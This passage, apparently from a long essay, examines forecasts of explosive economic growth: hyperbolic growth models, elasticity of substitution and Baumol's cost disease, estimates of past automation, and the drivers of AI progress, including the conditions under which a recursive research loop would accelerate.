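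Output stays finite because every stage is exponential, but growth in the next stage could still be startlingly fast. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 announcement, Hanson (1998) suggested that a new mode might begin within about 50 years, with the economy doubling every one month to four years. The paper's abstract instead gives a doubling time measured in days and allows a century for the change. Forecasts are likely to vary this much when they rest on only two past transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. A critic on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, since most of today's readers will be dead before anyone can check it.

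If the pattern continued, it would lead back to a singularity. Growth by a factor of 256 takes eight doublings, which last 120 years at 15 years each. If each new mode is a hundred times faster than the last, the next mode's eight doublings take about 14 months, and the following mode's take four or five days. All the later modes together would last less than two years.

### Random shocks and several inputs

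Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used estimates of gross world product (the output of the whole world economy) from 10,000 BC to 2019. He built his model on the general rule given earlier, with output in place of *N*, and estimated *B* at about 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore makes the economy grow nearly one and a half times as fast. He also added random shocks that push growth up or down at every moment. Their effects carry forward, so a plague in one century leaves a smaller economy for the next to build on.

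He fitted this model to the record and ran it thousands of times. In one run the economy exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it still had not exploded by AD 5000. When the runs started from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and the chance of no explosion ever was practically nil. These figures allow for random events and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

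The record gives some reason to think Roodman's model is wrong. When he fitted it to earlier data and used it to predict each later figure, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out near the top of the predicted range or above it, and output since 1990 has been low relative to the predictions. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 per cent a year. With the shocks left out, growth would have had to be about 6.5 per cent in 2019 for the model to produce an explosion in 2047. If the same rule starts from the actual growth rate, output becomes infinite in about 2069.

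Six years later, Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still had a median of 2047. He presents it as an outside view, based on how often growth has changed in the past, to contrast with the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, surveyed economists' detailed projections and found broad agreement that growth in world output per person will continue to slow.

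Roodman also built models with several inputs, which address the objection that a single factor cannot support a forecast. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. There is now four times as much to invest, so each input gains 4 units and reaches 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. One generation later, each input is 42 and output is 1,764. Output has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. Growth is still explosive with several inputs because output is invested in all of them.

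Whether output explodes depends on which inputs it can increase. In Robert Solow's standard growth model of the 1950s, output doesn't explode because technology and labour grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to the economy. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, output shot upwards, exhausted the resources and collapsed. Delays in adopting inventions also rule out literal infinity, as fixed delays did in the speed-doubling calculation.

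Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same idea to explain both the long acceleration and its end. For most of the last 10,000 years, extra output led to more people as well as more capital and better technology. Then richer families began to have fewer children, which broke the link from output to labour. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* adds that an economy doubling much faster than every 10 to 20 years would need radical changes in human fertility, unless machines can replace human labour. Computing could matter most here, because machines that did the work of people would restore the link. Records from when the link was intact can't show whether machines will restore it.

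### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps?

All these curves depend on estimates that become very rough before about 1800. Ben Garfinkel makes this a central criticism in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (September 2020), where he argues that the numbers are too poor to tell a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps.

The data sets are also less independent than they appear. What We Owe the Future's research note *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found that the economist Angus Maddison's pre-1500 estimates draw heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer took most of his figures from the same atlas. Its compilers wrote that they had not "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The atlas's total for the year 1 is almost twice what the 1960 formula gives, although that formula fitted its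 own 24 estimates to within about 7 per cent.

The problem is worse for output. Hanson used a series by DeLong (1998), who had no direct figures for income before 1820. As Hanson (2000) explains, DeLong noticed that between about 1850 and 1950 population grew faster when income per person was higher, and he used this relation to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. So in part of the series, estimated income per person is high because population was growing fast. Finding that growth and output rise together in such data is partly circular.

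Garfinkel fitted the general rule to population before 1700 and estimated that *B* lay between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which corresponds to plain exponential growth. He added that the data were too unreliable for his result to be strong evidence either.

Garfinkel also expects jumps because different things drove growth in different eras. Farmers cleared land and bred better crops. Industrial societies had fossil fuels, research laboratories, mass education and modern finance. In one account he cites, by the economic historian Robert Allen, trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Garfinkel said it would be very surprising if a single variable and some noise could describe all this.

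In an online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that if output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. Kremer's figures have population rising only about 40-fold in that time. Most people lived near subsistence, so output would have roughly tracked population, and growth must have sped up before the Industrial Revolution. But Christiano also noted that the result is very sensitive to the growth rate assumed. If output merely doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same method gives a 100-fold rise, which is not far from the estimates.

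He also argued that a long list of causes is a poor explanation for a sudden jump. If many causes vary independently, some rise early and others late, so their combined effect changes smoothly. Garfinkel answered that the causes were not independent, as Allen's account shows, and that historians generally believe they changed within the same few centuries. This seems right, and it suggests that the causes occurred as a linked set, like the conditions Mackie grouped as X.

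Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, because growth does not have to be exactly proportional to size and any *B* above zero leads to infinity. He accepted that the accelerations may have come in episodes but saw no reason why that should make another less likely. The writer Holden Karnofsky reached a similar view in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calling the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

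Whether growth accelerates smoothly or comes in jumps matters more for the date of an explosion than for its possibility. If growth accelerates smoothly, a forecaster can extrapolate the curve to a year such as 2047. If it comes in jumps, the present rate could last a long time, and the forecaster has to explain what will cause the next jump and why it will happen soon. With data this poor, it is safer to assume jumps, so a forecast based on computing needs evidence about computing itself.

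### Which curve will people watch next?

Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators in Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge, doubted both the growth curve and the choice of computing as the trend to follow. He wrote that people first watched population until its growth slowed, then energy use until that slowed too. They then turned to expansion into space and, before that had time to slow, to the memory and speed of computers. He thought it natural to pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is then the hottest trend and all of history looks like preparation for it. He compared such forecasts to a calculation he and his son had once made of when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

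Population fits this description very well, since von Foerster and his colleagues published their formula eight years before population growth peaked. Like Sharov and Gordon's point about bottlenecks, this example is a sound warning against choosing computing only because its curve is the steepest.

Chislenko's point has failed as a prediction so far, however, because computing has improved enormously in the 28 years since he made it in 1998. His examples are also few and come from his memory of what people were excited about, so we can't use them to estimate how often a favoured trend continues.

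Computing also deserves more attention than energy or rockets did, because a computer that can do research adds to the number of inventors. Population is the only other item on Chislenko's list that does this, and its growth accelerated over thousands of years. That growth slowed because parents wanted fewer children as they became richer. The number of computers doesn't depend on parents' wishes, but the people who pay for computers, supply their power or live near their data centres may decide that they want fewer of them.

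But the record of computing does not yet contain the feedback that makes the population record interesting. In Kendiukhov's model, as in the speed-doubling calculation, growth is exponential until the machines take over their own design, and hyperbolic afterwards. Kendiukhov assumed that processor performance doubles every 18 months and that the brain was 100 times as powerful as the best computers of the time. Starting from 2020, computers then reach the human level in ten years, and the model reaches infinity two years later, in about 2032. As he acknowledges, we cannot infer from the present trend how growth will depend on the designer's intelligence after the takeover, because many different rules would produce the same exponential curve beforehand.

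## When do slow factors hold back a fast one?

Max More thought that the slow parts of society hold back the fast ones, and Kurzweil answered that farmers who plough with oxen have not slowed Intel. Both can be right, because the effect depends on whether something else can replace the slow input. Tractors can do the work of oxen, but a chip factory has no substitute for electricity. Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another.

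### The formula

Suppose all the work in an economy falls into two groups: tasks that improve as fast as computing, and everything else. The constant-elasticity production function combines them as follows:

*Y* = [*a* × *X*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) × *Z*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

*Y* is total output, *X* is the amount of computing-like work done, and *Z* is the amount of all other work. Each equals 1 at the start. The weight *a* is the initial share of income going to computing-like work. The elasticity is σ (sigma). If computing-like work becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to other work, firms raise the ratio of *X* to *Z* by about σ per cent.

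Let *a* be 0.2, and let *X* rise a million-fold while *Z* stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1:

*Y* = 1 / (0.2/1,000,000 + 0.8/1) = 1.25

If *X* rises from 1 to 1,000 while *Z* stays at 1, output rises by only a quarter when σ is ½. If σ is 2, the exponents are ½ and 2, and output becomes (0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8)², or about 40,000. The outer exponent is undefined when σ is exactly 1, because its denominator is zero, but as σ approaches 1 the formula approaches *X*^0.2 × *Z*^0.8, which is about 4.

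| Elasticity | Output after a 10-fold gain in *X* | After 1,000-fold | After 1,000,000-fold | Final share of income going to the fast tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 16 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 51 | 40,000 | 99.6% |

When the elasticity is below one, the tasks are complements, and the scarce one limits total output. With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold improvement in computing raises output by 22 per cent, and a further hundred-thousandfold improvement brings the total gain to only 25 per cent. After that, output can grow only as fast as *Z*. When the elasticity is above one, firms replace slow tasks with fast ones, and the slow tasks become less important. Depending on the elasticity, a million-fold improvement in computing could therefore raise output by a quarter, 40,000-fold, or anything in between.

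### What is the true elasticity?

The last column of the table suggests a test. If the elasticity is below one, people should spend a shrinking share of their income on whatever improves fastest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, applied this test to American businesses and found that computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Meanwhile, the number of transistors on a chip has risen 50-million-fold since the 1970s.

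This is good evidence that the elasticity is below one, but poor evidence of how far below. Suppose the amount of computing grew a thousandfold relative to output (an illustrative figure) while its share fell from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent. For a fixed set of tasks, the formula gives an elasticity of about 0.95. With an elasticity of 0.3, the share would have dropped almost to zero. Jones and Tonetti can still use 0.3 because in their model people keep giving machines new tasks, which pushes the share back up.

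Jones and Tonetti based their elasticity of 0.3 between tasks on studies of substitution between capital and labour in general. A 2022 review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues settled on an average of 0.3, and two other studies estimated 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because a firm facing higher wages can also switch a task from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) likewise finds that models in which machines replace labour perfectly need an elasticity far above existing estimates.

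Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, looked at AI more directly. According to *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, he had a language model sort tasks by whether people can do them remotely, and about 34 per cent qualified. He assumed that AI could automate roughly these tasks, then estimated how easily they and the remaining tasks can replace each other.

Past estimates of elasticity may not apply to future machines, because they come from a world in which every machine did some of the work and left the rest to people. A machine that could do any job would replace labour in a way that a loom or a spreadsheet never did. Studies covering a few years also tend to find a lower elasticity than studies covering decades. A factory owner can do little in the first year after a price change, but over twenty years he can put up a different building, as owners did for electric motors.

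### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol noticed that live music kept getting more expensive. A string quartet needs the same four players and the same half-hour as it did in Haydn's day, but the players' wages have to compete with those in industries where each worker produces more every year. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It explains how an industry can take up a growing share of a country's spending because its workers do not become more productive.

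In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, people want radios and concerts in equal numbers. At first each worker can produce one of either in a week, so 50 make radios and 50 give concerts. If radio workers become ten times as productive, 9 of them can make 90 radios while the other 91 workers give 91 concerts. Total output rises by 81 per cent, although half the economy improved tenfold. If radio workers become a hundred times as productive, the town gets 99 of each, with 99 workers giving concerts. Output can never rise above 100 of each, because each concert still takes one worker a week.

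In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI. They argued that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", like the concert in the town example.

But Aghion and colleagues also showed that the same kind of model can produce explosive growth if machines take over every task, in research as well as in production. As long as production needs people, each additional machine per person adds less output than the last. Once production no longer needs people, doubling the number of machines doubles output, including the output of new machines.

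A simple example shows why research has to be included. Suppose that an economy's capital, its machines and buildings, is worth two and a half years' output, that people invest a fifth of output, and that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. If machines do all the work, output also grows by 3 per cent, an ordinary rate. If better designs double what each machine produces, growth rises to 11 per cent, and another doubling takes it to 27 per cent. When the machines also make the designs, a bigger economy does more research, which raises growth again, and output in the formula can reach infinity at a finite date. In the population record, higher output similarly led to more inventors, until falling birth rates broke the loop.

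### Seventy years of automation

Aghion and colleagues showed what could happen in principle, and Jones and Tonetti tried to find out how quickly it has been happening in the United States. In their model, output depends on a large number of tasks, which they call weak links, with an elasticity of substitution between them below one. People or machines can do any given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

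At the moment a firm switches, the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards. If a task costs 10 dollars by hand and 10 dollars by machine, and the machine's cost then falls by 3.6 per cent a year relative to the worker's, the machine is about twice as cheap after twenty years. This gives an equation for the growth of total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

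The baseline covers improvement in people's own performance and everything unrelated to machines. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was at most −0.1 per cent a year, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With capital's share averaging 35 per cent, these rates together account for TFP growth of 1.2 per cent a year.

To get these figures, Jones and Tonetti relied on an unusual measurement and on the assumption that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines. For example, long multiplication takes a person much longer than a machine, but a machine takes much longer to walk across a cluttered room.

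They also needed to know when machines took over each task. To search the literature, they used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that reads sources and writes reports, instead of hiring assistants. For each industry, it listed a hundred or more essential tasks that people could do and that already existed in 1950. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task, decade by decade. Across private business, the automated share of tasks rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4.2 per cent in the computer industry.

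Jones and Tonetti then asked how much productivity would have grown if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. They found that 87 per cent of later TFP growth would have disappeared. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and improving the machines further would have stopped mattering, just as improving radios further no longer matters.

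If machines had spread to new tasks but improved no faster than people, the same equation would give no growth at all, so the 87 per cent does not leave only 13 per cent for everything else. As with the two sides of Hebb's field, removing either factor removes nearly all of the gain. A forecast based on computing therefore cannot rely on faster chips alone, because people also have to find new work for them to do.

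The estimated loss of 87 per cent depends on the elasticity. At 0.1 the loss is 57 per cent, and at 0.5 it is 134 per cent, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The AI tool's estimates matter even more. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, the gap between machines and people shrinks from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and the result largely vanishes. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the "weak link" in their work. They used the same method in that draft, with an elasticity of 0.5, and concluded that practically all TFP growth would have disappeared. They also warn in the March draft, which gives the 87 per cent figure, that their numbers may change, and they published a newer version in November. The broad finding that growth needed both better machines and more uses for them is easier to trust than the percentage.

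### Unlimited software

The best-known example in the paper concerns a world with unlimited free software. If tasks earning a share *s* of income become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output multiplies by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output. Making it unlimited would raise output by about 2 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider machines that do an unlimited amount of all the mental work people could do at a computer, which they put at a third of income. With an elasticity of 0.3, that would raise output by less than a fifth. The table extends the calculation to larger shares.

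| Share of the economy that machines do without limit | Output at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

These figures are too low in one respect, because the formula leaves the replaced workers idle. If the people who did the mental work moved to the remaining jobs, were equally good at them, and doubled the labour available there, output would rise by almost half instead of less than a fifth, assuming an elasticity of 0.3. The 2 per cent in the example covers only what software does today. A program that could teach a class or run a laboratory would take over tasks from the other 98 per cent.

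Weak links also magnify losses. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports two figures from Jones and Tonetti's recent work. A tenfold gain on tasks worth 1 per cent of output raises total output by less than 1 per cent, while a tenfold loss on the same tasks immediately cuts it by 68 per cent. The 68 per cent figure matches an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2. At 0.5, the loss would be about 8 per cent.

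Neely compares this with a day in November 2026 when a faulty router at one radio site in Arkansas grounded flights across the United States. That is a good example of a weak link, but flights resumed, and the American economy did not shrink by two thirds. People repair the broken part or find a way around it. An elasticity as low as 0.2 is more believable for the first hours of a breakdown than for the decades that a growth forecast covers.

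### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to run two simulations of the future. In both, people spend some of each year's output on research, and new ideas improve machines a great deal and human workers slightly. Better machines take over more tasks in both research and production, which leads to more output and more ideas. In one simulation, all industries follow the past pattern of American private business, and in the other they all follow that of the computer industry.

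| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Human tasks passing to machines at the start | 1.7% a year | about 4% a year |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Result | income in 2060 is 13% above the old trend | income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |

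Growth explodes in the second simulation only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth in either simulation eventually falls towards the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 per cent a year. In the first simulation, though, nobody could tell from the growth figures which of these futures was coming until about 75 years had passed.

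They also worked out a rule for the intermediate case, in which the human tasks dwindle without ever quite disappearing. Growth explodes if the following number is above one:

(human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

For the private business pattern this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or just under 1, and for the computer pattern it is about 2. The more exact figure for private business is 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually settle at 19 per cent a year. At 0.90, it would settle at 9 per cent. The model therefore can't reliably forecast the distant future, even if the past pattern continues. The slow start is much better supported because it doesn't depend on the second decimal place.

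The second simulation is harder to take as a forecast because it has the economy growing by 4.2 per cent a year from 2020, which did not happen. It is more useful as a test of how much the weak links can delay an explosion. By May, Jones had raised the simulation's growth rate for 2040 to 13 per cent in his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

In his essay of the same name, Jones writes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links. He expects an outcome between the two extremes, and thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if nearly all the weak links are automated. Jones has been on leave from Stanford since the end of June 2026 as an employee of the AI company Anthropic, but he finished the essay before the company approached him.

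### Working round the weak links

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in this model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Coey accepts the model as an account of the past but suggests five changes for the future.

One concerns where research goes. In the model, each new idea improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct research at whatever was holding them back. Sperry developed the gyrocompass this way, and Sharov and Gordon gave the same explanation for the rapid progress of whichever industry limits growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models something similar, with machines that improve by learning from data. When tasks are complements, firms put more capital into the tasks with the least data, so the lagging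 tasks keep up and automation continues to spread.

But the remaining tasks are mostly the ones that earlier attempts failed to automate. Jones's example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the American military research agency. The reward for success was enormous throughout that time. Directed research is a good reason to expect faster automation than the model predicts, but it does not show that any particular task will be automated within ten years.

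Coey also proposes adding digital workers, AI systems that companies can multiply by investing in them. That would remove the slow growth of the human workforce from the model. But a digital worker is a machine, and the model already lets firms buy as many machines as they can afford. The digital worker adds the ability to do the tasks that existing machines cannot, so adding one that can do every task assumes that the weak links are gone.

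His third suggestion is to let people and machines do a task together. For example, a teacher with an AI assistant might manage more pupils. This would help wherever the person's part is small, but if the teacher must still do some of the work, the same limit reappears inside the task. Coey's two other points are that AI may change the process of discovery, and that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. The elasticity between computing power and researchers inside AI laboratories is a separate quantity from the economy-wide one and needs its own evidence. Coey admits that suggesting changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

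Companies can also reorganise jobs so that people spend more time on the work machines can't do. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the American think tank EIG, quotes a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if machines do 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. A lawyer who spends nine hours reading documents for each hour of advice could, if a machine did the reading, advise ten times as many clients, provided there were enough of them. This is true even if neither kind of work can replace the other. Reorganising her job increases the gain from automation, but her output then stops rising until a machine can give the advice too.

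The blog Bayesian Investor goes further, forecasting growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. It predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around the end of this decade, and that growth will not require any work that machines still cannot do by then. For example, a company that builds robots, mines and power stations does not need kindergarten teachers. On this view, the part of the economy without weak links splits off and grows on its own.

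Such a split could happen, but measured growth might stay modest even while machines covered large parts of the landscape. As the robots' products became cheaper, they would make up a smaller share of spending, and the services of nurses and musicians would make up a larger share. Output is therefore a poor measure of whether a singularity has occurred if most of the change takes place in goods that have become almost free.

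Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is a mistake because the formula applies to any slow input. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the limits after 2030. If energy supply grew by 10 per cent a year and nothing could replace it, output would soon grow by about 10 per cent a year too.

### How soon machines can do the last tasks

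Other models predict explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which AI lets capital reproduce itself, either because machines become better substitutes for workers or because they take over more tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model, built on a network of connected innovations, that can reach a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, show that even an ordinary textbook model produces explosive growth under certain parameter values.

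The two economists nevertheless consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. They are not sceptical about the technology, and say that an explosion in what AI can do is already happening. But they list five assumptions that would all have to hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
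- There are enough buyers for the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

Moll and Imas also recommend considering how much richer people would become, because growth rates are hard to picture. Income doubles in 15 years if it grows by only 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but a strange result doesn't by itself make a forecast wrong. The five assumptions are also not independent. If machines could do all work, including research, at low cost, the first and last would both hold, and firms would have a strong reason to invest.

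Hardly anyone in this argument disputes that tasks are complements. Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.3 in both of their simulations, and got 2.5 per cent growth in one and infinite growth in the other. Bayesian Investor says that Jones's own model would produce much faster growth with the blog's assumptions about robots. The camps disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the last human tasks more cheaply than people can, and whether people will still insist on having a person do some tasks.

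According to the AI tool's estimates, people still did 19 per cent of the tasks in American business in 2023. If machines keep taking over the remaining tasks at the historical rate of 1.7 per cent a year, that share will take almost 80 years to fall to 5 per cent. At the computer industry's historical rate, it would take about 32 years. For the share to fall to 1 per cent by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year from 2023, eight times the computer industry's rate.

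Past automation cannot settle whether such a jump is possible, because earlier machines each did a narrow range of work. Bayesian Investor points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for recent AI to have much effect on them, and cites the growing length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete. That trend is good evidence about mental work, but the claim that physical work will follow as quickly rests mainly on Bayesian Investor's judgement that robots now lack only more training and ordinary engineering. Jones's list of tasks that may need people for decades includes comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If he is right about even a few per cent of the economy, the elasticity between human and machine tasks determines how much automating the rest can achieve.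 That elasticity would no longer limit growth if machines could do all the tasks.

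## What drives progress in AI, and could it come to drive itself?

Machines will take over the last tasks still done by people only if AI keeps improving. That improvement requires algorithms, data and researchers as well as computers, which somebody has to design and pay for. Forecasters who start from computing nevertheless treat cheap computation as the cause of AI's progress. Computing would be a much better candidate for a single driver if machines could supply the other inputs themselves, starting with the research.

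### What it takes to get more computing

Chip makers kept Moore's law going at a steady pace by putting more and more research into it. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry had to raise its research effort by about 7 per cent every year to keep the same pace. Anyone who extended the trend four decades ahead in 1971 was also assuming that research budgets would keep growing.

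The computation that goes into AI has grown far faster than chips have improved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts Moore's law at a 32-fold gain over ten years. It also cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year, which comes to more than a million-fold over ten years. On a logarithmic scale, Moore's law accounts for about a quarter of that growth. Most of the rest came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer, with some help from chips designed for AI. Growth in training compute therefore depends largely on spending, which investors could decide to cut.

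Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected estimates of how fast the inputs to AI have been growing.

| What grew | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation for training notable models, since 2010 | 4- to 5-fold |
| World stock of AI computing power | 3.3-fold |
| Revenue of AI companies | about 3-fold |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold |
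| Efficiency of training algorithms | 1.5- to 3-fold |

Nearly every possible driver of AI progress has grown two- to fivefold a year over the same period. AI capabilities would track any of them about equally well, so a close match with computing is weak evidence that computing caused the progress.

### How much came from better algorithms

If training a model to a given standard took 300 computers last year and takes 100 this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used the published results of models trained between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the computation needed to reach a given standard halved about every eight months, a gain in efficiency of roughly 22,000-fold over the period. The computation used per model grew even more, and they found weak evidence that this growth had mattered more than better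 algorithms since 2014.

Researchers who compared a language model from 2016 with one from 2018 attributed 79 per cent of the improvement to greater size and 21 per cent to better algorithms. They used Shapley decomposition, which averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. Suppose both sides of a 3-by-4-metre field double. Whichever side doubles first adds 12 square metres, and whichever doubles second adds 24. The method therefore credits each side with 18, and the two shares add up to the whole gain of 36.

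Gundlach and colleagues tested the 22,000-fold figure on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They removed innovations from it one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Even after they added published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, the total stayed below 100-fold.

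They found most of the missing gain when they varied the amount of computation. The LSTM needed 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the curves for both designs to the amount of computation that notable models typically used in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching to the transformer. A better rule for dividing computation between a model's size and its training data adds 3.7-fold, and everything else adds 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured logarithmically. A developer with little computing power might have gained only 20-fold from ten years of algorithmic progress, which is less than the gain from Moore's law.

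These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the curves had to cover a roughly million-fold range of computation. An earlier version of the study put the total at 6,930-fold, and the revision halved it. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because a transformer's advantage grew with scale in the experiments themselves.

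If this is right, we can't simply divide the credit between computing and algorithms. The transformer would have been of little use on the computers of 1995, and the computers of 2023 would have achieved much less with LSTMs. In Mackie's terms, each is an INUS condition, insufficient on its own but a necessary part of one combination that produces progress. So a forecaster who expects algorithms to keep improving at the old rate is also assuming that companies will keep buying more computers.

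Data and later stages of training also complicate a forecast based on computing. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data and stopped at 2023. Since then, developers have made large gains by training models to reason through a problem before answering. One estimate equates these gains to a tenfold increase in computation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, discusses figures that OpenAI published on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. The score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so he concludes that nearly all the company's progress in those years came from later training and reasoning. The score then began to improve sharply again. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models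 on rather little text. But few people dispute that the models of 2025 were far better than GPT-4, and a forecaster who had watched only pretraining would have missed that improvement.

### The strength of a loop

Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for when that follows. Their basic model has three links:

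1. Researchers make algorithms more efficient. Their past discoveries may make the next one easier, by supplying tools, or harder, by using up the easy ideas.
2. More efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, even if the computation for training them stays the same.
3. More capable systems help the researchers to make the next discovery.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in the result when the cause rises by 1 per cent. To find the strength of a loop, one multiplies the elasticities along it. If algorithms that are 1 per cent better raise capability by 0.5 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.6 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, so the total is

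direct effect of past discoveries + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → discovery)

The threshold is one for the same reason that savings grow exponentially at a fixed rate of interest. A saver with 1 per cent more money earns 1 per cent more interest, so the total is exactly one and the balance grows at a constant rate. If the total is below one, growth slows. If it is above one, growth speeds up without anyone adding researchers or computers, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

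Suppose that the direct effect is 0.5. With a loop strength of 0.3, the total is 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. With a loop strength of 0.7, the total is 1.2, and each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last.

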